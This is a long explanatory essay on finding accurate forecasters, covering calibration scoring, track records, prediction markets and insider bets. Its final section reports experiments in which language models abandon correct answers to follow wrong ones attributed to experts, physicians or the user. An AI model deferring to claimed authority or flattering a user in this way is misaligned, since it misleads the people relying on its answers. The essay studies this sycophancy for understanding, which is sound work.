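Burgman and colleagues tested whether professionals can tell which of their peers will perform well. The 123 professionals rated themselves and each other before answering factual questions. They largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did. Years of experience, publications and qualifications didn't identify the best performers either.

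Marissa McBride, Fiona Fidler and Mark Burgman found much the same in 2012 when they asked ecologists to predict the results of studies about to appear in journals. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with experience, publication record or self-rated expertise. The ecologists gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, but these contained it only 49% to 65% of the time, compared with 76% for a group of students. The ecologists' best guesses were still closer to the truth on average, so they knew more than the students but were more overconfident.

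Esteem among colleagues may be misleading because a person can earn it without forecasting accurately, for example by explaining past events well, running a good laboratory or being generous with advice. In many fields nobody records forecasts, so colleagues can judge only these other qualities. People also tend to nominate experts who agree with them, as *Group Judgment Technology* warns. If an AI asks one specialist to recommend others, it may get a panel whose members all make the same mistakes.

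Numerical measures of reputation have been little better at identifying accurate forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein review two studies of forecasts in the life sciences that used the h-index, which combines a researcher's number of papers with how often others cite them. The h-index had no correlation with accuracy in the first study and a correlation of 0.15 in the second. In the first study, doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were also no better than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work. They may have known more about the trial but also hoped more for its success.

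### Answers to test questions

An AI can test people instead of asking about their expertise. The simplest test measures knowledge, but in Atanasov and Himmelstein's sample, scores on political knowledge had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy, a weaker link than Mellers and colleagues found. Tests that resemble the real task seem to work better. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, academics predicted the results of an experiment on key-pressing. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* notes that the non-experts who could answer a very simple question or had done well on similar problems did just as well as the experts.

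The best-known system for turning test answers into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Engineers and scientists have used it to estimate risks for which data are scarce, such as those from nuclear accidents and volcanoes. It works with quantities instead of yes-or-no events. For each quantity, experts give three numbers:

- a low one, which they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below;
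- a middle one, with a 50% chance;
- a high one, with a 95% chance.

They do this for the quantities that the organiser wants to know and for about ten test questions.

**Calibration.** The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares p, and call the shares that actually occur s. The mismatch between them is

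I = Σ s·ln(s/p)

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval counts as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. With N test questions, it is approximately the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I. A score near 1 means that the expert's answers look just as they should. A score of 0.001 means that a well-calibrated person would do this badly only one time in a thousand.

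**Information.** An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organiser sets a range of plausible values, based on the lowest and highest numbers that anyone gave. If r is the share of that range that each of the expert's four intervals covers, the information score is

Σ p·ln(p/r)

averaged over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole range, and it rises as the expert's ranges narrow.

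Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Each remaining expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that three experts answer ten test questions about how many trucks crossed a border in past months, and that the plausible range is always 0 to 1,000. The cut-off is 0.05:

| Expert | Typical low, middle and high numbers | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
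|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 500, 800 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 62% |
| B | 400, 500, 600 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |
| C | 450, 500, 550 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

A well-calibrated expert's outer numbers should miss the truth about once in ten questions. A's missed twice, B's four times and C's six times. C gives the most precise answers and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but is wrong too often. Calibration usually decides the weights because it can vary by a factor of hundreds, while information varies much less. In the optimised version of the model, the organiser chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. If that cut-off were above 0.10 here, A would get all the weight.

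### Does Cooke's model beat a plain average?

Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies done since 2006, when both were scored on the questions used to set the performance weights. This is a weak test, because the same answers determined both the weights and the score.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He set the weights with all but one of the test questions, forecast the missing one, and repeated this for each question in turn. Performance weighting then had no clear advantage over equal weighting. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against performance weighting. If an expert did badly on one question and well on the rest, leaving out the bad answer raises the expert's weight just when the model has to forecast that question.

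Colson and Cooke therefore held back a larger share of the test questions. They set the weights with 80% of them, scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weighting scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would happen about one time in a thousand.

Performance-weighted forecasts scored higher overall on the new questions, even though they were less well calibrated than equally weighted ones. Their calibration scores were about 75% as high, but they were about twice as informative, and the final score multiplies the two. When experts disagree, averaging all their probabilities produces a very wide range that usually contains the truth but may not help anyone make a decision. An aid agency might prefer the narrower performance-weighted range if it needs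 to know how many trucks to hire, or the plain average if it mainly wants to avoid surprises.

Ten questions are also too few to settle the weights reliably. If two of B's four misses had landed just inside the range, B's calibration would have matched A's at 0.83, and B's weight would have risen from 38% to 84%. An AI should be wary of a weight that depends so heavily on two answers. It could ask more questions or move the weights partway back towards equality.

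A harder objection is that people who do well on the test questions may not do well on the real ones. Even Colson and Cooke's validation compares performance on some test questions with performance on others, because researchers often use the model for quantities that nobody will observe for decades, if ever. The best an organiser can do is choose test questions that closely resemble the real ones. An AI might ask the ceasefire specialist how many days each of ten earlier truces lasted. She would have to answer from memory, because otherwise the test would measure only whether she looked the answers up.

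### Past forecasts

A track record measures how well someone forecasts directly, while test questions are used to predict it. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, people's scores on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.74 with their scores on the other half, with each half containing about 21 questions per person on average. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, if we pick two people at random, the one who did better on one half will also do better on the other about 77% of the time.

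Skill is less stable over time. The correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.37 in one comparison and 0.44 in another. At those levels, the better of two forecasters in one season would also be the better one in the next about 62% to 65% of the time. Among people who traded in the project's prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. Profits depend on timing and other traders' mistakes as well as knowledge, so they may be a noisier measure of skill.

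A forecaster's available record will often cover a different kind of question from the one an AI is considering, but performance does carry over to some extent. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's study of experts, calibration within a person's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it, and calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. A good record on elections in Latin America is therefore some reason to believe a forecaster about a ceasefire in Africa, but a weaker one than a good record on ceasefires would be.

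The drawback of track records is the wait for outcomes. The SAGE team, whose system pooled human and statistical forecasts, measured how soon a track record predicts accuracy better than psychological tests do. Before its first season in 2018, volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The team then used the tests and the volunteers' results so far to predict accuracy on later questions. Past performance was the better predictor by the time 20 questions had closed.

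Until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than the volunteer's scores did. This is partly because people who often revise their forecasts tend to be more accurate. It may also be because the scores were still based on few questions, since the average volunteer answered only 14 of the season's 188. Once 80 questions had closed, the best model explained 57% of the differences in skill between people, compared with 14% for a model that used only the tests and basic facts such as age and education.

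In the second season the team paid 547 people to make at least five forecasts a week, so differences in effort mattered less. Past scores were the best predictor of accuracy from the first check, which came after 20 questions. Education had been one of the better predictors among the volunteers, but it barely predicted accuracy among the paid forecasters, few of whom had degrees.

Measuring individuals better didn't improve the combined forecast by much. Every set of weights that the SAGE team tried in the first season beat equal weights, but the best set was only slightly better than the worst. Adding past accuracy to the psychological tests improved the combined forecasts only slightly in the first season and somewhat more in the second. Most errors cancel in a crowd of hundreds, so an AI gains most from distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones, even roughly, though exact weights should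 matter more on a panel of three.

### Signs that appear before the outcomes do

An AI can learn something about people's accuracy from how they forecast, even before any questions resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein measured how close each person's first forecast on a question was to the crowd's average at that time. This closeness had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on other questions, higher than any test, title or self-rating. It works because the average is usually more accurate than most individuals, so people far from it are usually wrong.

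Closeness to the crowd's average would be a bad way to find the rare person who knows something the crowd doesn't. A diplomat who has just heard that talks have collapsed will be far from the average for a good reason. Closeness also adds nothing to the average if everyone learns to imitate the crowd. It is safer for spotting careless forecasters than for ranking good ones.

People who revised their forecasts in small steps were also more accurate than people who made large jumps (a correlation of 0.45), as were people who updated often (0.32). Atanasov and Himmelstein put these signs into a statistical model along with reasoning tests, political knowledge, education and self-ratings. The model dropped any sign that didn't improve its predictions enough to justify the added complexity. It kept closeness to the crowd, the two revision habits, the reasoning tests and a willingness to make bold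 first forecasts. It gave no weight to education, political knowledge or self-rated expertise.

### Who improves the group?

The most accurate individuals aren't always the ones who help a panel most, because their errors may overlap with everyone else's. In 2015, David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed measuring each person's contribution by scoring the crowd with and without that person on many past questions and averaging the difference. Their method gives no weight to people who make the crowd worse and weights the others in proportion to how much they help.

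Suppose four people say 70% and a fifth says 30%. Their average is 62%, compared with 70% without the fifth person. Including the fifth person improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.49 to 0.38 if the event doesn't happen, and worsens it from 0.09 to 0.14 if it does. Now suppose events like this one happen 60% of the time. The fifth person is then a worse forecaster than the others, with an expected score of 0.33 against their 0.25. But including that person still improves the crowd's expected score by about 0.01, because the other four forecasts are too high.

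Weights based on individual accuracy would reduce the fifth person's influence, while contribution weights would increase it. Contribution weights also don't require estimating a separate correlation for every pair of people. When Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who had forecast almost 200 events, it beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. It also worked on economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank.

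A simpler approach is to rank people by recent accuracy and take a plain average of the top few. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick called such a group a "select crowd" in 2014. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, they found that averaging the top five gave accurate answers across a wide range of conditions. Using only the best person or averaging everyone worked well in some settings and badly in others.

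A select crowd of five is enough because the benefit of averaging shrinks quickly as people are added. If everyone is equally accurate, averaging five people achieves 80% of the possible reduction in squared error, and averaging ten achieves 90%. A sixth person therefore adds little, and including someone less skilled can easily make the average worse. Choosing a select crowd also requires only a rough ranking of forecasters, so it avoids most of the errors in estimated weights that cause the forecast combination puzzle.

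### The signs in order

The correlations below come from Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, except for the season-to-season figures, which come from an earlier study that they review. The third column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who looks better on that sign will be the more accurate:

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better forecaster | What the AI needs |
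|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores, same season | 0.74 | 77% | About 20 scored questions per person |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's average | 0.52 | 67% | Many forecasts from many people, but no outcomes |
| Small revisions | 0.45 | 65% | Repeated forecasts on the same questions |
| Past scores, previous season | 0.37 to 0.44 | 62% to 65% | A season of scored questions |
| Frequent revisions | 0.32 | 60% | Repeated forecasts on the same questions |
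| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% | A short test |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 53% | A short test |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 50% | One question |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% | One question |

Degrees and knowledge tests would probably be more informative in a less educated group that included people who never follow the news.

The table omits peer esteem and Cooke's scores because nobody measured them on these forecasters. Peer esteem probably belongs near the bottom, with degrees, and it takes more effort to collect. Cooke's scores are harder to place. Unlike a count of right answers, they test whether people know the limits of their knowledge. In the SAGE team's data, overconfidence on a political knowledge quiz predicted accuracy slightly better than the number of right answers did (correlations of about 0.15 and 0.10), but in the Good Judgment Project, the number of right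 answers did at least as well. Neither quiz was a full version of Cooke's method, which uses numerical ranges and questions chosen to match the real task.

If someone has no scored forecasts, their answers to ten well-chosen test questions are probably the best sign of accuracy an AI can get in an afternoon. If the person will keep forecasting, the AI should start scoring their forecasts immediately, because a few weeks of results on short-term questions may predict their accuracy better than the test.

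## Do prediction markets find the experts without credentials?

Forecasters only have a track record if someone scores their predictions. Prediction markets do this with money. Traders who forecast well have more to bet next time, so they can move the price further. They don't need credentials, and a self-described expert who keeps losing eventually has little left to bet.

### How money becomes weight

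Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how much influence each trader has if everyone follows the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs m, and a trader believes the event has probability p. If p is higher than m, the trader should spend this fraction of their wealth on the contract:

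(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is lower than m, the trader should bet the fraction (m − p)/m against the event. A trader who agrees with the price bets nothing.

The price settles where the bets for and against the event balance. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that this happens at

m = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + …

where each w is one trader's share of all the money in the market. The price is therefore a weighted average of what the traders believe, with wealth as the weight. After the event, each trader's wealth changes by a simple factor, which is the probability the trader gave to what happened divided by the probability that the price gave it.

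Suppose that three people each bring $100 to a market on whether a local truce will last a month. A professor of international relations, who has a poor feel for truces, says 90%. A student says 60%. A dispatcher whose trucks cross the front line every week says 30%. The price is 60%, so the professor spends $75 on contracts, the dispatcher bets $50 against the truce and the student stays out. The truce collapses. The three then bet on a second truce, which also collapses:

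| Trader | Starting wealth | First forecast | Wealth after first collapse | Second forecast | Wealth after second collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | $100 | 90% | $25 | 80% | $8 |
| Student | $100 | 60% | $100 | 50% | $77 |
| Dispatcher | $100 | 30% | $175 | 20% | $215 |
| *Market price* | | *60%* | | *35%* | |

The plain average of the second forecasts was 50%, but the price was 35% because the professor had already lost most of her money. After two rounds, her share of the total had fallen from a third to under 3%. Two outcomes are weak evidence, though. If the second truce had held, she would have finished with $57 and the dispatcher would have been back at $100.

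The wealth shares are also Bayesian probabilities. If an AI starts out thinking that each of the three is equally likely to be the one whose probabilities are right, then after two collapses it should think there is a 72% chance that it is the dispatcher, which is the same as the dispatcher's share of the money.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved that the price can't do much worse than the best trader, whoever that turns out to be. They scored each forecast by the natural logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69. Over any series of questions, the price's total score exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the best trader's starting share of the money. With 1,000 equally rich traders, the limit is 6.9 in total, or 0.07 per question over 100 questions. The proof assumes that nobody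 adds money later, but real traders can top up their accounts.

Cautious gamblers often bet a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. This is equivalent to starting from the market price and moving λ of the way towards one's own belief, as in the earlier formula for two sources. Each trader's weight is then proportional to wealth times λ, so people's confidence in their own knowledge affects the price. But unlike in a survey, overconfidence costs money. If the professor had used a λ of 0.2 on the first truce, the price would have been 49% and she would have kept $84 instead of $25.

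### Who sets the price?

Real traders don't all follow the Kelly rule, and many bet on what they hope will happen. Robert Forsythe and his colleagues studied this in the University of Iowa's market on the 1988 presidential election. Traders tended to favour the candidate they supported, yet the prices were accurate. The researchers credited a small group of "marginal traders", who posted offers close to the current price and showed little of this bias.

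Activity in today's much larger markets is also concentrated in a few accounts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups users of Kalshi, an American exchange, by how many trades they made:

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of money traded | Profit or loss per $100 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −$55.90 |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −$9.60 |
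| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −$9.50 |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −$1.60 |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +$1.50 |

The busiest group was the only one that made money, and its trades showed no partisan pattern. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports similar results from earlier studies of Polymarket, a rival that records every trade on a public blockchain. Those studies found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits and that a small minority of skilled accounts made the prices accurate.

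Some of the busiest traders' profit may have little to do with knowledge of politics. Luck plays a part, and a computer program can make money by offering to buy at 44 cents and sell at 46 all day. People who lose money also tend to quit before they reach 5,000 trades, which partly explains why the busiest group contains few losers.

An AI can use a market price without knowing who the traders are. A large account could belong to a professor of politics or to someone who left school at 16. On Polymarket, an AI could look up an account's past trades and treat them as a track record, though a skilled trader may use several accounts.

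### Markets against polls

An organiser can also reward accuracy by scoring people's forecasts and weighting people by their scores. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) compared this method with a market by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people in the Good Judgment Project to a market or to polls, in which people stated probabilities. In most other comparisons, including the famous one with the intelligence community's market, different kinds of people used each method.

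Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. Traders used play money and saw a ranking by earnings. Poll forecasters worked alone or in teams and saw a ranking by Brier score. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. The analysis left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so the result can't be due to them.

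Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past scores, and recalibrated the combined probability.

Old forecasts can badly skew a plain average. Suppose ten people say that a government has a 30% chance of falling, and then the army surrounds the palace. If only three of them update their forecasts, to 80%, the average rises to just 45%. In a market, the same three people might push the price most of the way to 80%, because the other seven aren't there to bet against them. Some of the market's lead over the plain average may therefore have come from fresher information rather than from giving more weight to better forecasters.

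The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. Traders may have little reason to tie up money for months, but a poll forecaster loses nothing by answering early. The winning polls also came from teams, whose members could share news and argue, while the traders had no teammates. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the polls' lead came from the weights. But it shows that an AI with people's past scores may not need a market to find the good forecasters.

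Traders may also know things that the price doesn't reflect. Someone who has run out of money, or who finds the likely profit too small to bother with, can still state a probability. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade and state their probabilities. Combining the prices with the stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

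### How accurate are the prices?

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) published a far larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that October, after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. They analysed about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects and periods from hours to years. Overall, events that the platforms gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

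This doesn't prove that betting real money identifies the experts. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus combines stated probabilities instead of running a market, and it gives more weight to people with better records. Decker (2026) also objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative.

The remaining errors varied by subject. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reported for the Israeli science site *Hayadan* that the platforms overestimated the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and likewise found that calibration depends on the subject. On Kalshi, it also depended on the time left and the size of the trades. An AI that finds a market price of 45% for a ceasefire should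 therefore check how similar contracts have turned out before it trusts the price.

*How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* describes a smaller market that specialised in questions like that one. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi ran it in three rounds during 2023 and 2024, covering 55 events. About 300 people traded in each round, and many of the later recruits were students. Each trader got €10 to start with and could keep any winnings, and the highest earner took home €198.

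The researchers compared the market with Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two public sites that poll forecasters, on about 25 similar questions. The market's average Brier score was 0.046 and the polls' was 0.073, although both sites already weight people by past accuracy. But about nine-tenths of the gap comes from six forecasts about Argentina's 2023 presidential election, according to the researchers' table of forecasts. Without those six, the scores are nearly tied at 0.018 and 0.022. The wording and deadlines of the questions also didn't always match.

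Specialists have sometimes kept up with markets or beaten them. Klement's *Can prediction markets predict?* describes a study in which Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright examined Kalshi's forecasts of American economic statistics. Kalshi's prices were unbiased and added some information, but they weren't necessarily better than surveys of professional economists. Polymarket's forecasts of American flu hospitalisations and measles cases in 2025 and 2026 didn't beat standard forecasting methods.

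Companies that sell forecasts have published comparisons too. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares Good Judgment's superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 central bank meetings, and Good Judgment made the same comparison on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets run by Servan-Schreiber's own firm. These companies chose the questions and methods and would profit from a good result, so their tests deserve less trust than independent ones.

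### Rich traders and thin markets

Wealth measures forecasting skill only if people earned it by forecasting. Suppose the professor had brought $800 to the first truce market and the other two $100 each. The price would have been 81% instead of 60%. After her loss she would still have held $421 of the $1,000, and the second price would have been 52% instead of 35%. The market would eventually have corrected her influence, but until then an aid agency using either price would have had a worse forecast.

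Play money avoids this problem if everyone starts with the same amount and can get more only by forecasting well. But it may give people less reason to try. Strijbis and colleagues review one study that found no difference in accuracy between play-money and real-money markets, and two that found real-money markets were more accurate.

Large sums don't guarantee accuracy either. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined 2,500 markets with $2.5 billion in trades. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, they found that Polymarket was the least accurate platform and Kalshi the second least accurate. They suggested that traders copy one another, which would lead them to make similar errors.

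In a thin market, an expert may find nobody to trade with. Organisers can fix this with an automated trader that always offers a price, as Strijbis and colleagues did. But under their pricing rule, each further step towards 0% costs more, so people with only €10 may be unable to lower an unlikely event's price to match the probability they believe is right. This may partly explain why their market overestimated the chance of events by about 10% on average.

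Traders can also tamper with the outcome. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, mentions manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around betting platforms. An AI that uses such a market to forecast the temperature may predict the manipulated reading instead of the actual temperature.

### Traders with inside information

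The best-informed trader may be someone who already knows the answer. Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado that came hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). In *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, Overton and Pan (2026) found a spike in bets on war an hour before the American strikes began. The timing doesn't prove that these traders already knew the outcome, since some may have been watching aircraft movements or guessing well.

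Insiders have good reasons to hide. An officer who bets on a secret operation risks prison, and any trader gets a better price if nobody else knows what they know. They may split their bets among several accounts or wait until the last hour to bet. They also won't tell an AI their job title, although in their case it would be very informative.

A single insider may barely move the price. In the Kelly model, suppose a contract on an attack trades at 10% and an officer with 1% of the market's money is certain the attack will happen. She bets everything she has, and the price rises to 10.9%. When the attack happens, her wealth grows ninefold, which would give her more influence on later prices, but it is too late to improve this forecast and she may never bet again. The price moves further only if she brings a lot of money or other traders notice her bet and copy it.

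An AI could watch for insider bets by checking whether new accounts have suddenly staked large sums on an unlikely event. An enemy could do the same, and Landymore (2026) warns in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that markets are broadcasting military plans to the world. If exchanges manage to keep insiders out, prices will reveal fewer secrets but also less of what the best-informed people know.

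## How do language models respond to a claim of expertise?

When a prompt includes a forecaster's job title alongside the forecast, the title can change a language model's answer even if nobody intended it to. Titles don't affect a market price, because traders never have to give one. Two experiments from early 2026 measured how much a claim of expertise changes models' answers.

### Advice chosen by coin flip

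Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave 900 yes-or-no questions to four models: Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The questions were split equally among reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. Each model answered first without advice, then again after reading that one, three, five or nine "friends", "experts" or "other LLMs" (large language models) had all given the same answer. The researchers invented these advisers and chose their answers at random, so the advice was right half the time regardless of who supposedly gave it.

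Larger groups had more influence, and experts had the most. These are the results when nine advisers all gave the wrong answer:

| Type of question | Wrong without advice | Followed nine "experts" | Followed nine "other LLMs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10% to 12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4% to 11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 13% to 38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

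The answers that follow wrong advice include some that the model would have gotten wrong anyway. After accounting for these, experts changed about a quarter of the answers on reading comprehension, while other LLMs changed only about one in twenty. Friends had about as much influence as other LLMs.

For Llama, the researchers could also see the probability the model gave each answer. On reading comprehension, nine experts who gave the same wrong answer raised that answer's log-odds by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for other LLMs and 2.31 for friends. By the earlier voting formula, a shift of 7.97 is right for nine independent people who are each correct 71% of the time. That would be a modest estimate of real experts' accuracy, but the shift is much too large if the nine usually make the same mistakes.

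In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave the models opposite answers. The models rarely changed their original answers, doing so in 7% to 13% of cases when the human was described as an expert and 4% to 10% when the human was described as a friend, depending on the type of question. Of these changes, 81% to 95% were towards the human's answer with an expert, compared with 28% to 40% with a friend. The models were therefore responding to the word "expert" rather than to human advice in general.

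### From medical student to physician

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether endorsements from people of higher rank influence models more. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying, without reasons, that a person of a given rank thought the answer was, for example, B. Each field had four ranks, which in mathematics ran from high-school student to professor. For every question, a person of each rank endorsed the correct answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another.

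The clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Without any endorsement, the model got 54.3% right.

| Who endorsed an answer | Change in accuracy if the endorsement was right | Change in accuracy if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
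| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

When a physician endorsed an answer, the model was 92.4% accurate if that answer was right and 18.7% accurate if it was wrong. A first-year student's endorsement of the correct answer made the model less accurate.

The model also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer options. Entropy fell by 0.261 when the endorsement came from a physician but rose by 0.131 when it came from a first-year student. An AI forecaster that reacted this way would move towards an expert's mistake and state it with more certainty, which the Brier score penalises heavily.

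Results from other models were harder to interpret. On the mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 29.5% without an endorsement and 40.9% after a professor endorsed a wrong answer. Besides supplying an opinion, the extra line presumably changed how the model handled the question format. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the models write out their reasoning. Several models were built to reason step by step, so the experiment doesn't show how those models would respond in normal use.

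### When is it a mistake to follow the label?

Authority bias means trusting a source more than its reliability warrants because of its rank. A model that follows an expert is therefore not necessarily biased. Suppose a model is 88% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and an expert with independent knowledge says no. If such experts are right 90% of the time, the model should switch to no, with 55% confidence. If they are right 70% of the time, it should stay with yes but lower its confidence to 76%. If they are right half the time, it should ignore them.

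In both experiments, the supposed experts were no more accurate than the friends or students, so the label carried no information. But the models had no way to detect this, and outside the experiments a physician is more likely than a first-year student to know the answer to a medical exam question.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose 38.1 points when the physician was right and fell 35.6 points when the physician was wrong. Physicians' answers would therefore improve its accuracy overall if they were right more than 48% of the time. Real physicians would probably be right that often, because they have had to pass exams like this one.

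An advanced degree was almost unrelated to forecasting accuracy in Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, with a correlation of 0.01. If a model treats a professor's forecast of a war the way it treats a physician's answer to an exam question, it will give the forecast far too much weight.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence sometimes supports the wrong answer. They leave open how much weight a claim of expertise deserves, which they think depends on the AI's role and the stakes.

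### Newer models

Mammen and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the four models Bajaj and Tiganj used were already outdated in 2026. Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer.

Claims attributed to credible sources, such as professors and textbooks, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own opinion did. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. The models also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 50% or 20%.

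Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared a "verified source" with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer. Eight models answered trivia questions in their own words. These are the increases in wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of them:

| Model | Verified source gives a wrong answer | Self-described expert gives a wrong answer |
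|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly responded to a claim of expertise from either a source or the user, so a capable model need not defer to authority on questions like these. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 responded very differently depending on which of the two made the claim. Models may therefore treat "a regional specialist says 70%" differently from "I'm a regional specialist and I say 70%".

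### Users who call themselves experts

The trivia results suggest that some recent models don't flatter self-described experts. But the results can't show how much claiming expertise affects a model's response, because that would require a comparison with users who give the same answers without claiming expertise.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user's claimed expertise affects how often seven small models agree with the user. The user stated a wrong answer and in some prompts also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert such as a professor. Without any claim of expertise, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Varying the claimed level of expertise changed each model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points.

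This seems to conflict with the steep effect of rank that Mammen and colleagues found, but their setup differed. Their endorsements came from a third party and followed the question. Here the opinion came before the question and from the user, whose opinion already had a strong effect without a title. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it raised deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. An AI's answer may therefore depend on where in the prompt someone mentions a title.

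If the ceasefire specialist tells an AI about her job and her 70% forecast, the larger risk may be that the AI agrees with her because she is the user. Even recent models vary greatly in how often they agree with users. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, though the users in that test claimed no expertise.

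### Would the same thing happen with forecasts?

Nobody seems to have published the test suggested earlier, in which a model gets the same forecast with and without a credential. The experiments above mostly used questions with known answers, and the advisers gave no reasons. A model is usually less certain about a forecasting question, so it has more reason to use advice. It can also move part of the way towards an expert's probability instead of choosing between yes and no.

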